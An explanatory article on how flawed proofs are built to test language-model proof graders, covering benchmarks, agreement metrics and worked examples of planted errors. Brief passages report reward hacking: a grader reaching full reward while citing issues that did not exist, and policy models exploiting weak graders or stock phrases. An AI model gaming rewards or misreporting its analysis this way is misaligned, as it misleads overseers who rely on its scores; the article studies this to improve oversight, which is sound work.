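# Flawed proofs as tests of automated proof graders: how they are made, how realistic they are and what graders miss

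## What a proof grader does and why it is tested with flawed proofs

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and judges it. It may return a verdict of right or wrong, a score, or a list of errors. Some papers call it a verifier or a judge. Graders came into use once language models began to write competition-level proofs faster than mathematicians could read them. Graders also make mistakes, so researchers test them on proofs whose quality they already know. Some of these are real failed attempts that experts have marked. Others are correct proofs that someone has deliberately altered at a chosen place to introduce an error. Planting errors takes less work than collecting them and gives more control, but a planted error may be easier to spot than a real one, or may not be an error at all.

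### Why a correct answer is not enough

Much of the measured progress of AI in mathematics has been on problems with a short final answer. A program can check each answer against the known one, so developers can run thousands of checks without a mathematician. *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why this does not carry over to proofs. The first is that many problems have no final answer to check. For example, the first problem of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO) fixes positive integers k and d and asks for a proof that, for every sufficiently large odd number n, every digit of n^k in base 2n is greater than d. Since the problem already states the conclusion, points can be awarded only for the argument.

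The other reason is that a problem's final answer, if it has one, may reveal little about the argument behind it. Problem 2 of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) asks for all pairs of positive integers a and b for which the greatest common divisor of a^n + b and b^n + a stays constant once n is large. Anyone might guess the answer, (1, 1), after trying small numbers, but the hard part is proving that no other pair works.

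*The Open Proof Corpus* (Dekoninck, Petrov and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a correct final answer comes with an invalid proof. Human judges checked the proofs in solutions with correct final answers to 112 problems from MathArena, a public platform that tests models on recent competitions. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 had similar final-answer accuracy. When a valid proof was also required, Gemini lost 8% of that accuracy and o3 lost almost 30%, leaving o3 with correct proofs for only 59.5% of its answers. Newer models may well do better, but final-answer scores alone could not have shown this difference between the two.

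The flaws in proofs that reach correct answers are fairly ordinary. *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (2025) lists circular arguments, small cases tested in place of a proof, extra assumptions added to the problem, and invented lemmas that sound plausible but are false. Small cases can mislead because a pattern may fail later. For example, n² + n + 41 is prime for every n from 0 to 39 but equals 41² when n is 40. Models rarely flag any of these flaws, so a failed proof usually reads like a finished one. Among more than 1,700 incorrect solutions that Dekoninck and colleagues analysed, only 114 included an admission that the model could not solve the problem, and o3 wrote all but five of those.

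Proof assistants are one way around this difficulty. In Lean, a widely used one, the author writes the proof in a formal language and a program checks every step. But Ma and colleagues describe automatic translation from ordinary prose into such languages as brittle, and Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026) point out in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* that only a tiny proportion of the research literature exists in Lean. An expert must also decide whether the formal statement captures what the problem's author meant. As long as most proofs are written in prose, a person or a program has to read and check them in that form.

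### What goes in and what comes out

Every grader receives a problem and a candidate proof. It may also receive a reference solution, which is a correct proof to compare against, a marking scheme, which lists the parts of a proof that earn points, or both. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) use a Full setting, in which the grader receives all four documents, and a Blind setting, in which it receives only the problem and the candidate proof. Ma and colleagues also tested graders that received just one of the two optional documents.

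A marking scheme turns "mostly right" into arithmetic. Problem 2 of USAMO 2025 concerns a real polynomial of degree n with no repeated roots and a nonzero constant term. Every real divisor of a certain lower degree k has a zero among its coefficients, and the contestant must prove that the polynomial has a nonreal root. The scheme that Ma and colleagues print for it adds up to 7:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to the case n = k + 1;
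- 2 points for a pigeonhole argument that two of the polynomials left after dividing out a single root have a zero coefficient in the same position;
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
- 2 points for the lemma that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct.

A proof with a flawed lemma can earn at most 5, and one that stops after the pigeonhole step at most 3. Working through specific examples earns nothing. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the grading schemes in this dataset from the reference solutions, and experts judged about 85% of them reasonable and of high quality, so even in the Full setting the grader sometimes gets a poor scheme.

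The Full setting suits competitions, because organisers produce solutions and marking schemes anyway, but new theorems come with neither. Ospanov and colleagues acknowledge that their own grading method needs both documents and that most uses outside competitions, such as peer review, lack them. In the Blind setting, the grader must work out for itself what a correct proof would require. This is harder, and anyone checking a proof of an open problem has to do the same.

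Graders' outputs vary more. The judges of the Open Proof Corpus marked each proof correct or incorrect, with a short justification. Ma and colleagues, like Ospanov and colleagues, use the 0–7 scale of the major olympiads. *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (Luong, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) reduces that scale to four labels, Correct (7 points), Almost (6), Partial (1) and Incorrect (0), to reduce the noise in fine-grained scores. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses three levels: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for a fatal flaw. Its grader must also summarise the issues it found before it gives the score.

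Other graders have to locate the error. The one in *LeanPRM* (2026) labels each numbered step correct or incorrect and then gives an overall verdict, and it earns no reward in training if the verdict contradicts the labels. For *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), human annotators separate fatal errors, which break the chain of reasoning, from recoverable ones, which a small correction would fix. They need not record anything after the first fatal error. In a research paper, the location can be as coarse as "Theorem 1". The evaluation in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) uses a second language model to decide whether the location the grader named matches the known location of the error.

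This extra output matters because a grader can reach the right score for a bad reason. Shao and colleagues found that their grader could get full reward in training by scoring a flawed proof correctly while reporting issues that did not exist. They trained another model to check whether the reported issues were real and justified the score. After they added this check to the reward, the average quality of the grader's analyses, as measured by the checking model itself, rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores did not change.

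### Where graders work and what a wrong acceptance costs

The most visible use of proof graders is in benchmarks. *ComBench* (2026), a set of olympiad combinatorics problems, scores proofs with a model that follows a rubric, and it reports a manual audit of 50 of those scores, five for each of ten models. The MathArena team graded USAMO 2026 with a semi-automatic procedure based on a jury of models because, as *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) explains, the biases of model judges can make comparisons between models unreliable. A grader that is equally lenient with every model inflates the scores without changing the ranking, but one that favors a particular model's way of writing may rank the wrong model first. Luong and colleagues built an automatic grader for their proof benchmark but still based all their main results on grading by human experts.

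Grading errors matter more when the grader is used in training. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many attempts, each attempt gets a reward, and training makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those with high rewards. Shao and colleagues used their grader's score as the reward for a model that writes proofs. If such a grader accepts a flawed proof, the model learns to write more proofs like it.

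The clearest evidence of that process comes from medical and science questions, so it applies to proofs only by analogy. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares training against a weak grader, which agreed with a reference panel 76–82% of the time, and a strong one, which agreed 92% of the time. Under the weak grader, the reward rose sharply while the panel's score improved much less and then levelled off, whereas under the strong grader the two moved closely together. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of noisy graders in training, cites a result on graders that score individual reasoning steps. A model trained against such a grader lost 43% of the reward it had gained when its responses were rephrased, which means that part of the gain had come from wording. The same review reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases can raise the average rate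 of wrong acceptances to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B, an older model.

Graders also filter proofs before a person reads them, and experts lose time on each flawed proof that a grader accepts. In December 2025 Feng and colleagues ran Aletheia, a research agent built on Google's Gemini Deep Think, on 700 conjectures that a public database of Paul Erdős's problems still listed as open. Aletheia's built-in grader accepted 212 responses as potentially correct. The mathematicians could settle 200 of them, and 137 of those, or 68.5%, were fundamentally flawed. Another 50 were valid but answered a reading of the problem that Erdős had not intended. The remaining 13 correctly solved the intended problem. The filter was still useful, because the team could not have read output on all 700 problems. The team spent more time tracing earlier solutions in the literature and working out which problem was intended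 than it spent on wrong proofs. The paper gives no human grades for the 488 responses that Aletheia held back, so it does not show how many good proofs were among them.

Graders are also used to pick the best of several attempts at one problem, where a wrongly accepted proof displaces a better one. Ma and colleagues had graders choose among 16 proofs. The proofs chosen by a simple grader that returned only right or wrong averaged 2.48 points out of 7. Those chosen by their best 0–7 grader averaged 4.14, and those chosen using human grades averaged 4.62.

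### Natural errors and planted errors

A natural error is one that a person or a model made while trying to write a correct proof. Natural errors are the obvious test material, but experts have to label them. *Proof or Bluff?* (2025), an early study of models on USAMO 2025, used four graders who were former members of national IMO teams or finalists in the selection for them. They first practised on three problems from the year before. Thirteen judges of similar background spent four weeks on the Open Proof Corpus, which holds 5,062 proofs of 1,010 problems, written by six models. IMO-GradingBench, from Luong and colleagues, holds 1,000 proofs with expert grades from 0 to 7, roughly balanced across its four labels. Sets with finer annotation tend to be smaller. For *RefGrader*, experts marked the precise errors in 90 solutions.

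Experts also miss errors. Dekoninck and colleagues had about a tenth of their corpus graded twice, and the two judges agreed on 90.4% of those proofs. If each judge errs independently with probability p, they agree when both are right or both are wrong, so (1 − p)² + p² = 0.904 and p is about 5%. The independence assumption makes this estimate too low. Most of the disagreements came from errors that one judge had overlooked, and an error subtle enough to escape one expert has a fair chance of escaping two, who then agree on the wrong label. On the finer 0–7 scale, annotators working for Ma and colleagues came within one point of each other on 87.5% of the proofs that more than one of them graded.

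Researchers also can't choose which kinds of natural error they collect. Dekoninck and colleagues adjusted their choice of competitions as they went, aiming for problems that models solve about half the time. This helps balance correct and flawed proofs but doesn't control which kinds of mistake appear. If a grader misses twenty flawed proofs in such a set, someone still has to work out what they have in common.

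To plant an error, a person or a program takes a correct proof and breaks it at a chosen place, so the error's location, type and intended point deduction are recorded before any grader sees the proof. Ospanov and colleagues did this by hand for the six USAMO 2025 problems, aiming each error at an item of the marking scheme. They then built TROJAN, a pipeline in which a language model criticises and revises its own flawed proof. Label validity means that a planted error is a real error and warrants the recorded deduction. An altered line that turns out to be harmless, for example, makes the label invalid. Realism is a separate property and means that planted errors resemble natural ones in kind, place and difficulty. A glaring false equation in an otherwise polished proof can have a valid label and still be unrealistic.

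### Measuring a grader

Once the true grades are known, evaluators compare them with the grader's grades, mainly using four measures.

- Bias is the average of the given grade minus the true grade. A positive value means the grader is too generous.
- Root-mean-square error (RMSE) is the square root of the average squared gap between the two grades. It is in points, and a few large misses can dominate it.
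- Quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) is 1 minus a ratio. The numerator is the average squared gap between given and true grades, and the denominator is the average squared gap that random pairing of the same two sets of grades would produce. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and negative values are possible.
- The true negative rate is the share of wrong proofs that the grader rejects.

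Papers often also report Pearson correlation, which measures how closely the points fall along a straight line when the given grades are plotted against the true ones. This is not enough. For example, suppose a grader marks four proofs as follows.

| True grade | Given grade | Gap | Squared gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The correlation is nearly perfect at 0.998, but the gaps across the four proofs add up to 6, so the bias is +1.5 points per proof. The squared gaps average 3.5, so the RMSE is 1.87. QWK compares that 3.5 with the average squared gap when each true grade is paired with each given grade. Over these sixteen pairs the average is 12, so QWK is 1 − 3.5/12, or about 0.71.

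Correlation does not reveal the problem because it is unaffected by a constant shift or stretch of the scale. This grader shifts grades upward and compresses the range 0–7 into 3–7. Subtracting 1.5 from every grade it gives would remove the bias and raise QWK to 0.87, and the compression accounts for the remaining shortfall from 1. QWK alone can also mislead. Ospanov and colleagues use a threshold of 0.70 for acceptable automatic scoring, taken from educational testing, and the grader in the example meets it while giving three points to a proof that deserves zero.

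The true negative rate depends on the lowest grade that counts as a pass. If a grade of 6 or more passes, the example grader rejects the proofs worth 0 and 2 but accepts the one worth 5, a rate of two in three. If only a 7 passes, it rejects all three. The rate also depends on the task. A program that Luong and colleagues built to check short final answers rejected 274 of 275 wrong ones, but it had the correct answer for comparison and didn't have to follow an argument.

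A grader can also get a high rate by being harsh, since one that rejects everything scores 100%. *Checking the Checkers* cites a less extreme case, AceMath-7B-RM, a model that scores mathematical answers. On a test set whose wrong responses were artificial corruptions, it accepted only 2.0% of the wrong responses but also rejected 39.2% of the correct ones.

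## Errors planted by people and by fixed rules

Ospanov and colleagues plant errors by a method they call backward construction. They start from a correct proof, match each part to an item of the marking scheme, choose a target grade, then damage the parts that should lose points. Because they choose the grade first, they can decide how many weak, middling and nearly perfect proofs the test will contain.

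### A worked example

The usual proof that √2 is irrational is short enough to show the whole procedure. Suppose that √2 = p/q, where p and q are positive integers with no common factor. Squaring gives p² = 2q², so p² is even. The square of an odd number is odd, so p must be even. Let p = 2r. Then 4r² = 2q², so q² = 2r², and q is even by the same argument. So 2 divides both p and q, which contradicts the assumption that they have no common factor.

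A marking scheme for this proof could give 2 points for putting the fraction in lowest terms, 2 for deducing that p is even from the fact that p² is, 2 for showing that q is even, and 1 for the contradiction.

If the target grade is 4, deleting the words "with no common factor" produces it. The proof loses the 2 points for lowest terms. It also loses the last point, because an even numerator and denominator, as in 6/4, are a contradiction only if the proof has said that the fraction is in lowest terms. The middle of the proof still gets its 4 points.

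This dependence rules out some score profiles. For example, no proof along these lines can score a 5 by losing the 2 points for lowest terms but keeping the point for the contradiction. Anyone who picks target grades at random has to check the resulting profile against the logic of the proof.

Another way to damage the proof is to change a reason and leave its conclusion alone. For example, one could replace the remark about odd squares with the claim that p is even because any divisor of a square divides its root. That rule is false, since 4 divides 36 but not 6. It holds for 2 because 2 is prime, so p is still even and the later steps still follow.

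| Item | Points available | "No common factor" deleted | False rule about divisors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest terms | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| p² even implies p even | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| q even | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Contradiction | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Total | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The score of 5 in the last column is correct if the marker deducts points for the false rule only once. The step for q relies on "the same argument", so a stricter marker could also deduct those 2 points and give a 3. Whoever plants the error has to decide whether to deduct points for both steps before recording a grade.

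Catching the missing words also takes different skills from catching the false rule. When the words are missing, every line before the last is true, and a grader has to notice that something was left out. To catch the false rule, the grader has to doubt a general claim even though it gives a correct result in this case.

Some changes leave the proof correct. Replacing "with no common factor" with "not both even" weakens the assumption, but the proof is still complete because the last step needs only the weaker version. A test set that recorded this change as a 3-point error would penalise graders for correctly giving the proof full marks.

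### Trojan-Bench(H)

Ospanov and colleagues' hand-made USAMO 2025 set, Trojan-Bench(H), contains 48 candidate solutions. The team took the problems, reference solutions and marking schemes from MathArena and drew the target grades at random.

An example they wrote for Problem 1, the one about the digits of n^k in base 2n, shows how small a planted error can be. The reference solution proves that the k lowest digits are all greater than d once n is larger than 2^(k−1)(d + 1). It also notes that there are no other digits, since n^k is less than (2n)^k. The flawed version leaves out this note and is otherwise nearly identical. Its remaining statements are all true, but it no longer explains why checking k digits is enough. The marking scheme gives the last point only for showing that n^k has at most k digits, so the flawed version gets 6.

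That deduction is correct under this scheme but not obvious without the scheme. The reference solution introduces the remark with "Obviously", so a marker in the Blind setting might reasonably let the omission pass.

Errors near the start of a proof lose far more marks. Problem 6 concerns a ring of cupcakes and n people, each of whom could cut the ring into n stretches that are each worth at least 1 to that person. The contestant must show how to share out the cupcakes so that everyone gets a total worth at least 1 to them. The proof links people to stretches of the ring in a graph and then applies Hall's theorem, a standard result on when everyone in a group can be paired with a different item. One flawed solution links people to single cupcakes instead. It then applies Hall's theorem and the later reduction to the wrong graph, and the experts gave it 0. The team deliberately set heavier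 penalties for errors in foundational steps like this one, and MathArena's marking schemes for USAMO 2026 include similar overarching deductions.

The team also classified the errors by type.

| Error type | What it covers | Count | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Logical gap | Unjustified claims of many kinds; the broadest category | 27 | 35% |
| Misapplied theorem | A theorem whose conditions do not hold, or the wrong theorem altogether | 18 | 23% |
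| Conceptual error | A wrong construction or a misreading of the problem | 12 | 16% |
| Computational slip | A minor mistake that leaves the overall argument standing | 8 | 10% |
| Incomplete justification | Correct as far as it goes, with some steps or conditions unexplained | 6 | 8% |
| None | No error | 6 | 8% |

The 48 solutions have 77 entries because many contain more than one error. If each "None" marks one intact proof, the other 42 solutions contain 71 errors, about 1.7 each. A grader can therefore find a real error in a proof and still give it the wrong grade, and the grade alone doesn't show which errors the grader missed.

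Logical gaps are the most common error in the table because the team found them the easiest to control and to spot. The mix of errors therefore reflects what was convenient to plant, and there is no reason to expect students or models to make errors in the same proportions. The categories also overlap. For example, the missing remark about digits in Problem 1 could count as a logical gap or as an incomplete justification.

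To check the grades, two experts independently marked all 48 solutions, using a tool that showed the problem, marking scheme, reference solution and candidate solution together. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution. Automated graders have to match this agreed grade, which protects the benchmark if a planted error loses more or fewer marks than its author intended. The team borrowed the procedure from GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, but dropped its final stage, in which non-experts attempt the material, because olympiad proofs are too specialised for them.

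Before they conferred, the two experts agreed with a QWK of 0.76, higher than that of any language model the team tested. They gave identical grades to 58% of the solutions, or about 28 of the 48, and came within one point on 85%. They differed by more than two points on about three solutions. Both experts had the correct proof and the marking scheme, so some of the spread in graders' scores on this benchmark comes from real uncertainty about partial credit.

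The two experts' grades had a correlation of 0.89 but a QWK of 0.76, which is puzzling. The two measures are equal when both sets of grades have the same average and spread, and the experts' averages differed by only 0.08 points. The gap would then have to come from the spread, with one expert's grades varying about 1.8 times as much as the other's. That is possible, but the team may instead have computed QWK another way, such as problem by problem, in which case 0.76 may understate how well the experts agreed.

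### Fixed rules and mechanical checking

A program can plant errors too, and in formal logic it can also confirm that each one is real, provided the notation lets it check steps by calculation. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, use such notations for ProofGrid, a benchmark of 15 tasks on which they tested 24 models. The tasks cover writing proofs, checking them, restoring hidden parts and filling gaps. The proofs are in propositional logic, which deals with "and", "or", "not" and "if", or in equational logic, where equals are replaced by equals. The main notation is simple enough to explain in a short prompt, and a program marks the answers without help from a person or another model.

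In one of ProofGrid's notations, a step is valid if its conclusion is true whenever its premises are, so a program can test a planted error by trying every combination of true and false. Suppose a correct proof infers "if A then C" from "if A then B" and "if B then C", and a fixed rule swaps the letters in the conclusion to give "if C then A". There are only eight combinations to try. When A and B are false and C is true, both premises are true but the new conclusion is false, so the swap has produced a real error at a known place.

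A different rule might turn the conclusion into "if not C then not A". This means the same as the original, so the program finds no counterexample among the eight cases and can discard the altered proof before any grader sees it. A person who plants errors in prose has no such test and could easily let a harmless change through, as with "not both even" in the proof about √2.

The guarantee holds only if the program is correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou point out that the correctness of several synthetic logic datasets depends on Python code that the datasets' creators wrote from scratch. They found that the published rule for "there exists" in one of these datasets, FLD, leaves out a necessary condition. Given "some number is even", a proof may call that number c, but only if c is a new name. Without this condition, a proof could also use c for the number in "some number is odd" and conclude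 that c is both even and odd. A program with that gap would certify false steps as correct. Arkoudas and Batzoglou recommend using an established proof system, which reduces the amount of new code that could be wrong.

Formal errors also leave out much of what makes olympiad grading hard. Deleting "no common factor" from the √2 proof leaves a silent omission in prose, but in a formal version the last line would fail because it cites the missing assumption, and a checker could point to that line. Formal steps are also either valid or invalid, so a grader can't deduct one point out of three for a thin justification. ProofGrid deliberately avoids mathematical content to keep models from relying on remembered facts, but a misapplied theorem in an olympiad proof is often an error about such a fact.

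In ProofGrid, models often wrote proofs containing a faulty step and then rejected the same inference when they saw it on its own. Arkoudas and Batzoglou measured this with the Epistemic Stability Index, which scores how well a model's proofs agree with its separate judgments of what follows from what. Even the strongest models were often inconsistent. A grader of prose proofs may therefore recognise an error in isolation yet miss it in the middle of a long argument, although this evidence concerns models' own proofs rather than proofs they were grading. The same analysis found explanations that contradicted themselves and verdicts that changed partway through an answer.

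The strongest models did well on the basic tasks, but no model solved the hardest ones. Scores varied widely between models. On the simplest proof-writing task, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94% and GPT-4.1 scored 35%. Both models are now old, so these scores are better evidence of how well the benchmark separates models than of what current models can do.

### Flaws that experts revise

Errors in prose can also start as rough drafts that experts improve. For *FindTheFlaws*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) built five datasets of worked solutions and arguments, with notes on their errors, to study scalable oversight, which means finding ways for people or weaker models to check the work of stronger ones. The datasets go well beyond mathematics and mix planted errors with natural ones. The counts below cover the items the team considers reliable.

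| Dataset | Items | Where the errors come from | How the team confirmed them |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPQA Diamond Plus (science) | 382 | Drafts by GPT-4, mostly changed by experts | Specialists, most with a PhD |
| Modified TheoremQA (mathematics, science, finance) | 190 | Expert-written solutions that GPT-4 corrupted | Manual review |
| Python650 (programming) | 1,266 | Bugs that GPT-4 planted, and GPT-4's arguments about the programs | Test cases and programmers |
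| Adversarial MedQA (medicine) | 222 | GPT-4's own mistakes | Two clinicians per question |
| CELS (law, surgery and the invented language Lojban) | 372 | Mistakes by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | Two or three experts per sentence |

GPQA Diamond Plus involved the most expert work. Each specialist received a draft solution that argued for a wrong answer and had to make it subtle enough to fool a non-expert with internet access and time to check the formulas. The solution also needed a clear first error, so that other experts would agree on the step where it went wrong. The specialists changed 165 of the 198 drafts and accepted the other 33 unchanged.

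For Modified TheoremQA, the team divided expert-written solutions into numbered steps and had GPT-4 introduce an error into one step, identify the step and explain the error. They then checked every result by hand. Some original solutions had mistakes or too little detail to verify, and sometimes GPT-4 had not introduced a reasonable error. The team kept 95 of the 187 questions that had detailed solutions in the original collection.

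Python650 includes only planted bugs that made a program fail at least one automated test and that GPT-4 missed when asked to look for them. This selection makes the set hard for GPT-4, but a model that tends to miss different bugs may find these easy.

In later tests, reported in *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), the team measured separately whether a model can tell that a solution is flawed and whether it can name the flaw. For the first they used F1, which combines the share of accepted solutions that are correct with the share of correct solutions that the model accepts. The best F1 was 0.80 on GPQA Diamond Plus and 0.87 on Modified TheoremQA. These scores are less impressive than they look, because half of the solutions in each set are correct and a model that accepted every solution would score 0.67.

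The best model identified the annotated first error in 69% of the flawed GPQA solutions and 87% of the flawed TheoremQA ones. On GPQA Diamond Plus, GPT-4o was about as good as o3-mini and Claude Opus 4 at telling flawed solutions from correct ones, but worse at identifying the error. All these models date from 2025 or earlier.

Recchia and colleagues gave o3 the correct solution alongside the flawed one and asked it to identify the first error. Its answer matched the annotation in 79% of the GPQA cases and 91% of the TheoremQA cases. Some of the disagreements are probably mistakes by o3, but others may be cases where the first error is debatable, even though the annotators were told to make it clear.

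These results are also hard to apply to proofs. Every flawed GPQA solution ends in a wrong answer, as do all but four of the flawed TheoremQA solutions. A grader can reject these solutions without finding the error, by solving the question itself and comparing answers. This does not work for "prove that" problems, because the flawed proof ends in a true statement.

Python650 suggests that flaws in an argument are much harder to identify when its conclusion is right. When a written argument reached the wrong verdict about a program, the best model identified the problem with the argument 77% of the time, and a human baseline reached 60%. When the argument reached the right verdict for bad reasons, the figures fell to 40% and 26%. Part of the drop may come from ambiguous annotations, since the human experts rarely agreed with one another on arguments of this second kind. Still, a flawed proof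 of a true theorem is more like the second kind than like a science solution that ends in the wrong answer.

### Cost, control and variety

Trojan-Bench(H) gives the finest control, because each error has a location, a type and a point deduction, but it has only 48 solutions. The team worked on it from January to April 2026, while also preparing a larger set of model-written flaws. A program can produce many more formal examples. ProofGrid has about 3,000 items, and Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2025), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of Language Models With Formal Proofs*, released more than 10,000 deduction problems with proofs. Most of the work goes into the notation and the checker, and each additional example takes very little effort.

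FindTheFlaws also shows that planting errors can save annotators work. The clinicians who annotated GPT-4's natural medical errors spent a median of 29 minutes on each question, and the team still marked 97 of the 319 questions as unreliable because neither clinician had reached the official answer. In the surgery set, the two reviewers disagreed in about 20% of cases about whether a sentence was objectionable. Medical questions may be harder to settle than mathematical ones, but an annotator of natural errors also has to find what is wrong, while someone checking a planted error starts with a claim about where it is.

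The main weakness of Trojan-Bench(H) is its lack of variety. Its 48 solutions are flawed copies of six reference proofs, about eight from each, so a grader that misunderstands one problem can fail on a whole group of solutions. For some purposes the effective sample size is closer to six than to 48. The solutions also take the same approach as the reference proofs, whereas real contestants and models often take a different one. A grader in the Full setting then has to decide whether an unfamiliar argument works, but on Trojan-Bench(H) it can do much of the task by looking for differences between the solution and the reference proof.

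Fixed rules produce an even narrower range of errors, since a program that swaps letters makes only that kind of error. A grader could do well by learning to recognise the errors a rule typically produces, without getting better at logic.

Experts can base planted errors on the mistakes they know people make, but they can't always make those errors convincing. The FindTheFlaws team changed the answer choices for 19 GPQA questions, most often because a specialist could not argue well enough for any of the original wrong answers. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that planted flaws are always somewhat artificial, and that their mix of errors may differ from what a deceptive model would produce.

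## Errors planted by a language model in one pass

Having an expert write each flawed proof is slow, so several teams have used a language model instead. The model receives a correct proof, or sometimes only a theorem, and a description of the error wanted. It returns a flawed proof, which the team keeps only if a separate check confirms that it is wrong in the intended way. The model gets one attempt at each error, whereas in TROJAN it revises its flawed proof repeatedly.

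The check has to catch harmless changes, like "not both even" in the proof about √2, as well as errors that are too obvious or were already in the original proof. In the usual proof, n² + n is even because it equals n(n + 1), and one of two consecutive integers is always even. A model asked to break this proof might write n(n + 2) instead of n(n + 1), which anyone would spot. If the original had begun "let n be positive" when the theorem covers all integers, the model could report that gap as its planted error, even though the supposedly correct version has it too.

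### Five ways to spoil a Lean proof

It is easy to confirm that an altered Lean proof is wrong, because Lean itself accepts or rejects it. Ulusan, Akbudak and colleagues (2026) used this in *FormalRewardBench* to build 250 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect proof of the same theorem. Language model graders could be useful even where Lean can check proofs, because in reinforcement learning Lean gives a nearly finished proof the same zero as a hopeless one, and developers would like a grader that can tell them apart. The benchmark doesn't quite test this ability, since every pair contains a correct proof, and a model could score well on it but still be poor at ranking two failed attempts.

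The theorems come from MiniF2F, a collection of 488 competition problems stated in Lean. The correct proofs come from DeepSeek-Prover-V2-671B, a model that specialises in Lean, and Claude Opus 4.5 produced the incorrect versions using five strategies. The examples below are from the paper.

| Strategy | What Claude started from | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimal change | A correct proof | To get a < c from a < b and b < c, the proof gives the two facts to the transitivity rule in the wrong order |
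| Misleading comments | A failed proof by another model | A proof of n × 0 = 0 swaps the factors, then cites the rule for n × 0 instead of 0 × n; comments present the steps as sound |
| Python code | The problem | For 2 + 2 = 4, a Python script tests the sum and prints "Verified!" |
| Forced mistake | The theorem | A proof of n + 0 = n cites the rule for 0 + n |
| Verbose proof | The theorem | A proof of n + 0 = n derives two extra equations before its last step |

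Two of these strategies don't plant a mathematical error. The proofs with misleading comments were real failures by the DeepSeek-Prover and Gödel-Prover model families, so the errors are natural and Claude added only the comments. The Python scripts may compute the right answer, and are wrong only because the task calls for a Lean proof. For the forced mistakes, the team had Claude sort the errors in failed proofs by the same provers, then asked it to make common kinds of mistake, such as citing the wrong hypothesis.

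Claude wrote three candidates for each theorem and strategy. A candidate passed the first check only if Lean could parse it but rejected it. A further filter removed superficial failures, such as an "unexpected token", and kept failures such as a type mismatch, where the proof supplies the wrong kind of object. Python scripts did not go through the Lean checks. The team randomly sampled 50 surviving pairs from each strategy and read ten of each 50.

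The rejection test is needed even for small edits. For example, the prompt suggests replacing `ring`, an automatic tactic for algebraic identities, with `omega`, one for linear arithmetic on whole numbers. Either can prove n + m = m + n, so the swap would leave a proof of that theorem valid. Ulusan and colleagues don't report how many candidates Lean accepted.

It isn't clear whether Lean checked the verbose proofs. According to the paper, Claude was to make sure these proofs were incorrect, but the printed prompt is for a long, complete proof and doesn't mention mistakes. Any error is therefore unprompted, and only Lean could separate the incorrect proofs from the correct ones. The Lean checks reportedly covered strategies 1 to 4, and the verbose proofs are strategy 5. However, two of the paper's appendices number the strategies differently, with verbose proofs first and Python fifth. The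 phrase "1 to 4" probably comes from that numbering, in which case Lean did check the verbose proofs.

### A flaw that may not be one

The paper's example of a verbose proof has a problem of its own. The theorem is n + 0 = n for a natural number n. The proof first establishes two equations, both correctly:

- h1: n + 0 = 0 + n
- h2: 0 + n = n

It then calls `linarith`, a tactic that proves statements by combining linear equations and inequalities. According to a comment, this call is the error because `linarith` cannot finish the proof and `exact h2` is needed.

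Checked by hand, the `linarith` call should succeed, so the "incorrect" proof is correct. To prove an equation, `linarith` proves that each side is at most the other, in each case by assuming the opposite and looking for a contradiction. If n + 0 > n, subtracting n from both sides gives 0 > 0, which is false. Assuming n + 0 < n leads to a contradiction in the same way. The tactic doesn't need h1 and h2, though chaining them would also give the result.

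The suggested repair, however, should fail. The command `exact h2` works only if h2 and the goal are the same statement once Lean has unfolded the definitions. Lean defines addition by recursion on the second number, so n + 0 unfolds to n, but 0 + n does not when n is unknown. Proving that 0 + n equals n takes induction, so h2 doesn't match the goal.

Running the file in Lean would settle the question, but Ulusan and colleagues don't say whether they compiled their illustrations. `linarith` belongs to Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library, so the proof would fail without importing Mathlib, but that isn't the error described in the comment. The theorem is a toy written for the appendix, so the slip doesn't mean that any of the 250 pairs has a wrong label. It does show how a correct proof can be given a convincing explanation of an error it doesn't contain.

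### How the graders did on Lean proofs

The team tested 26 models in four groups: large commercial models, models trained to judge answers, general open models, and models trained to write Lean proofs. In the pointwise test, a model scores a correct proof and a flawed one separately and must give the correct one the higher score, so a tie counts as a failure. In the pairwise test, it is given both proofs together and must pick the correct one whichever order they appear in. Random guessing would succeed about 25% of the time on this test, and a model that always picked the first proof would score zero.

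Claude Opus 4.5 scored highest on both tests, with 70.1% on the pointwise test and 59.8% on the pairwise test. The table shows the pairwise results for each strategy, in percent, and the last column is the average across all five strategies.

| Model | Minimal change | Comments | Python | Forced mistake | Verbose | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 46 | 52 | 72 | 50 | 60 | 56.0 |
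| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 42 | 32 | 56 | 42 | 42 | 42.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 26 | 40 | 38 | 46 | 36 | 37.2 |
| Selene-1-70B (judge) | 44 | 44 | 96 | 18 | 20 | 44.4 |
| CompassJudger-14B (judge) | 28 | 34 | 100 | 12 | 2 | 35.2 |
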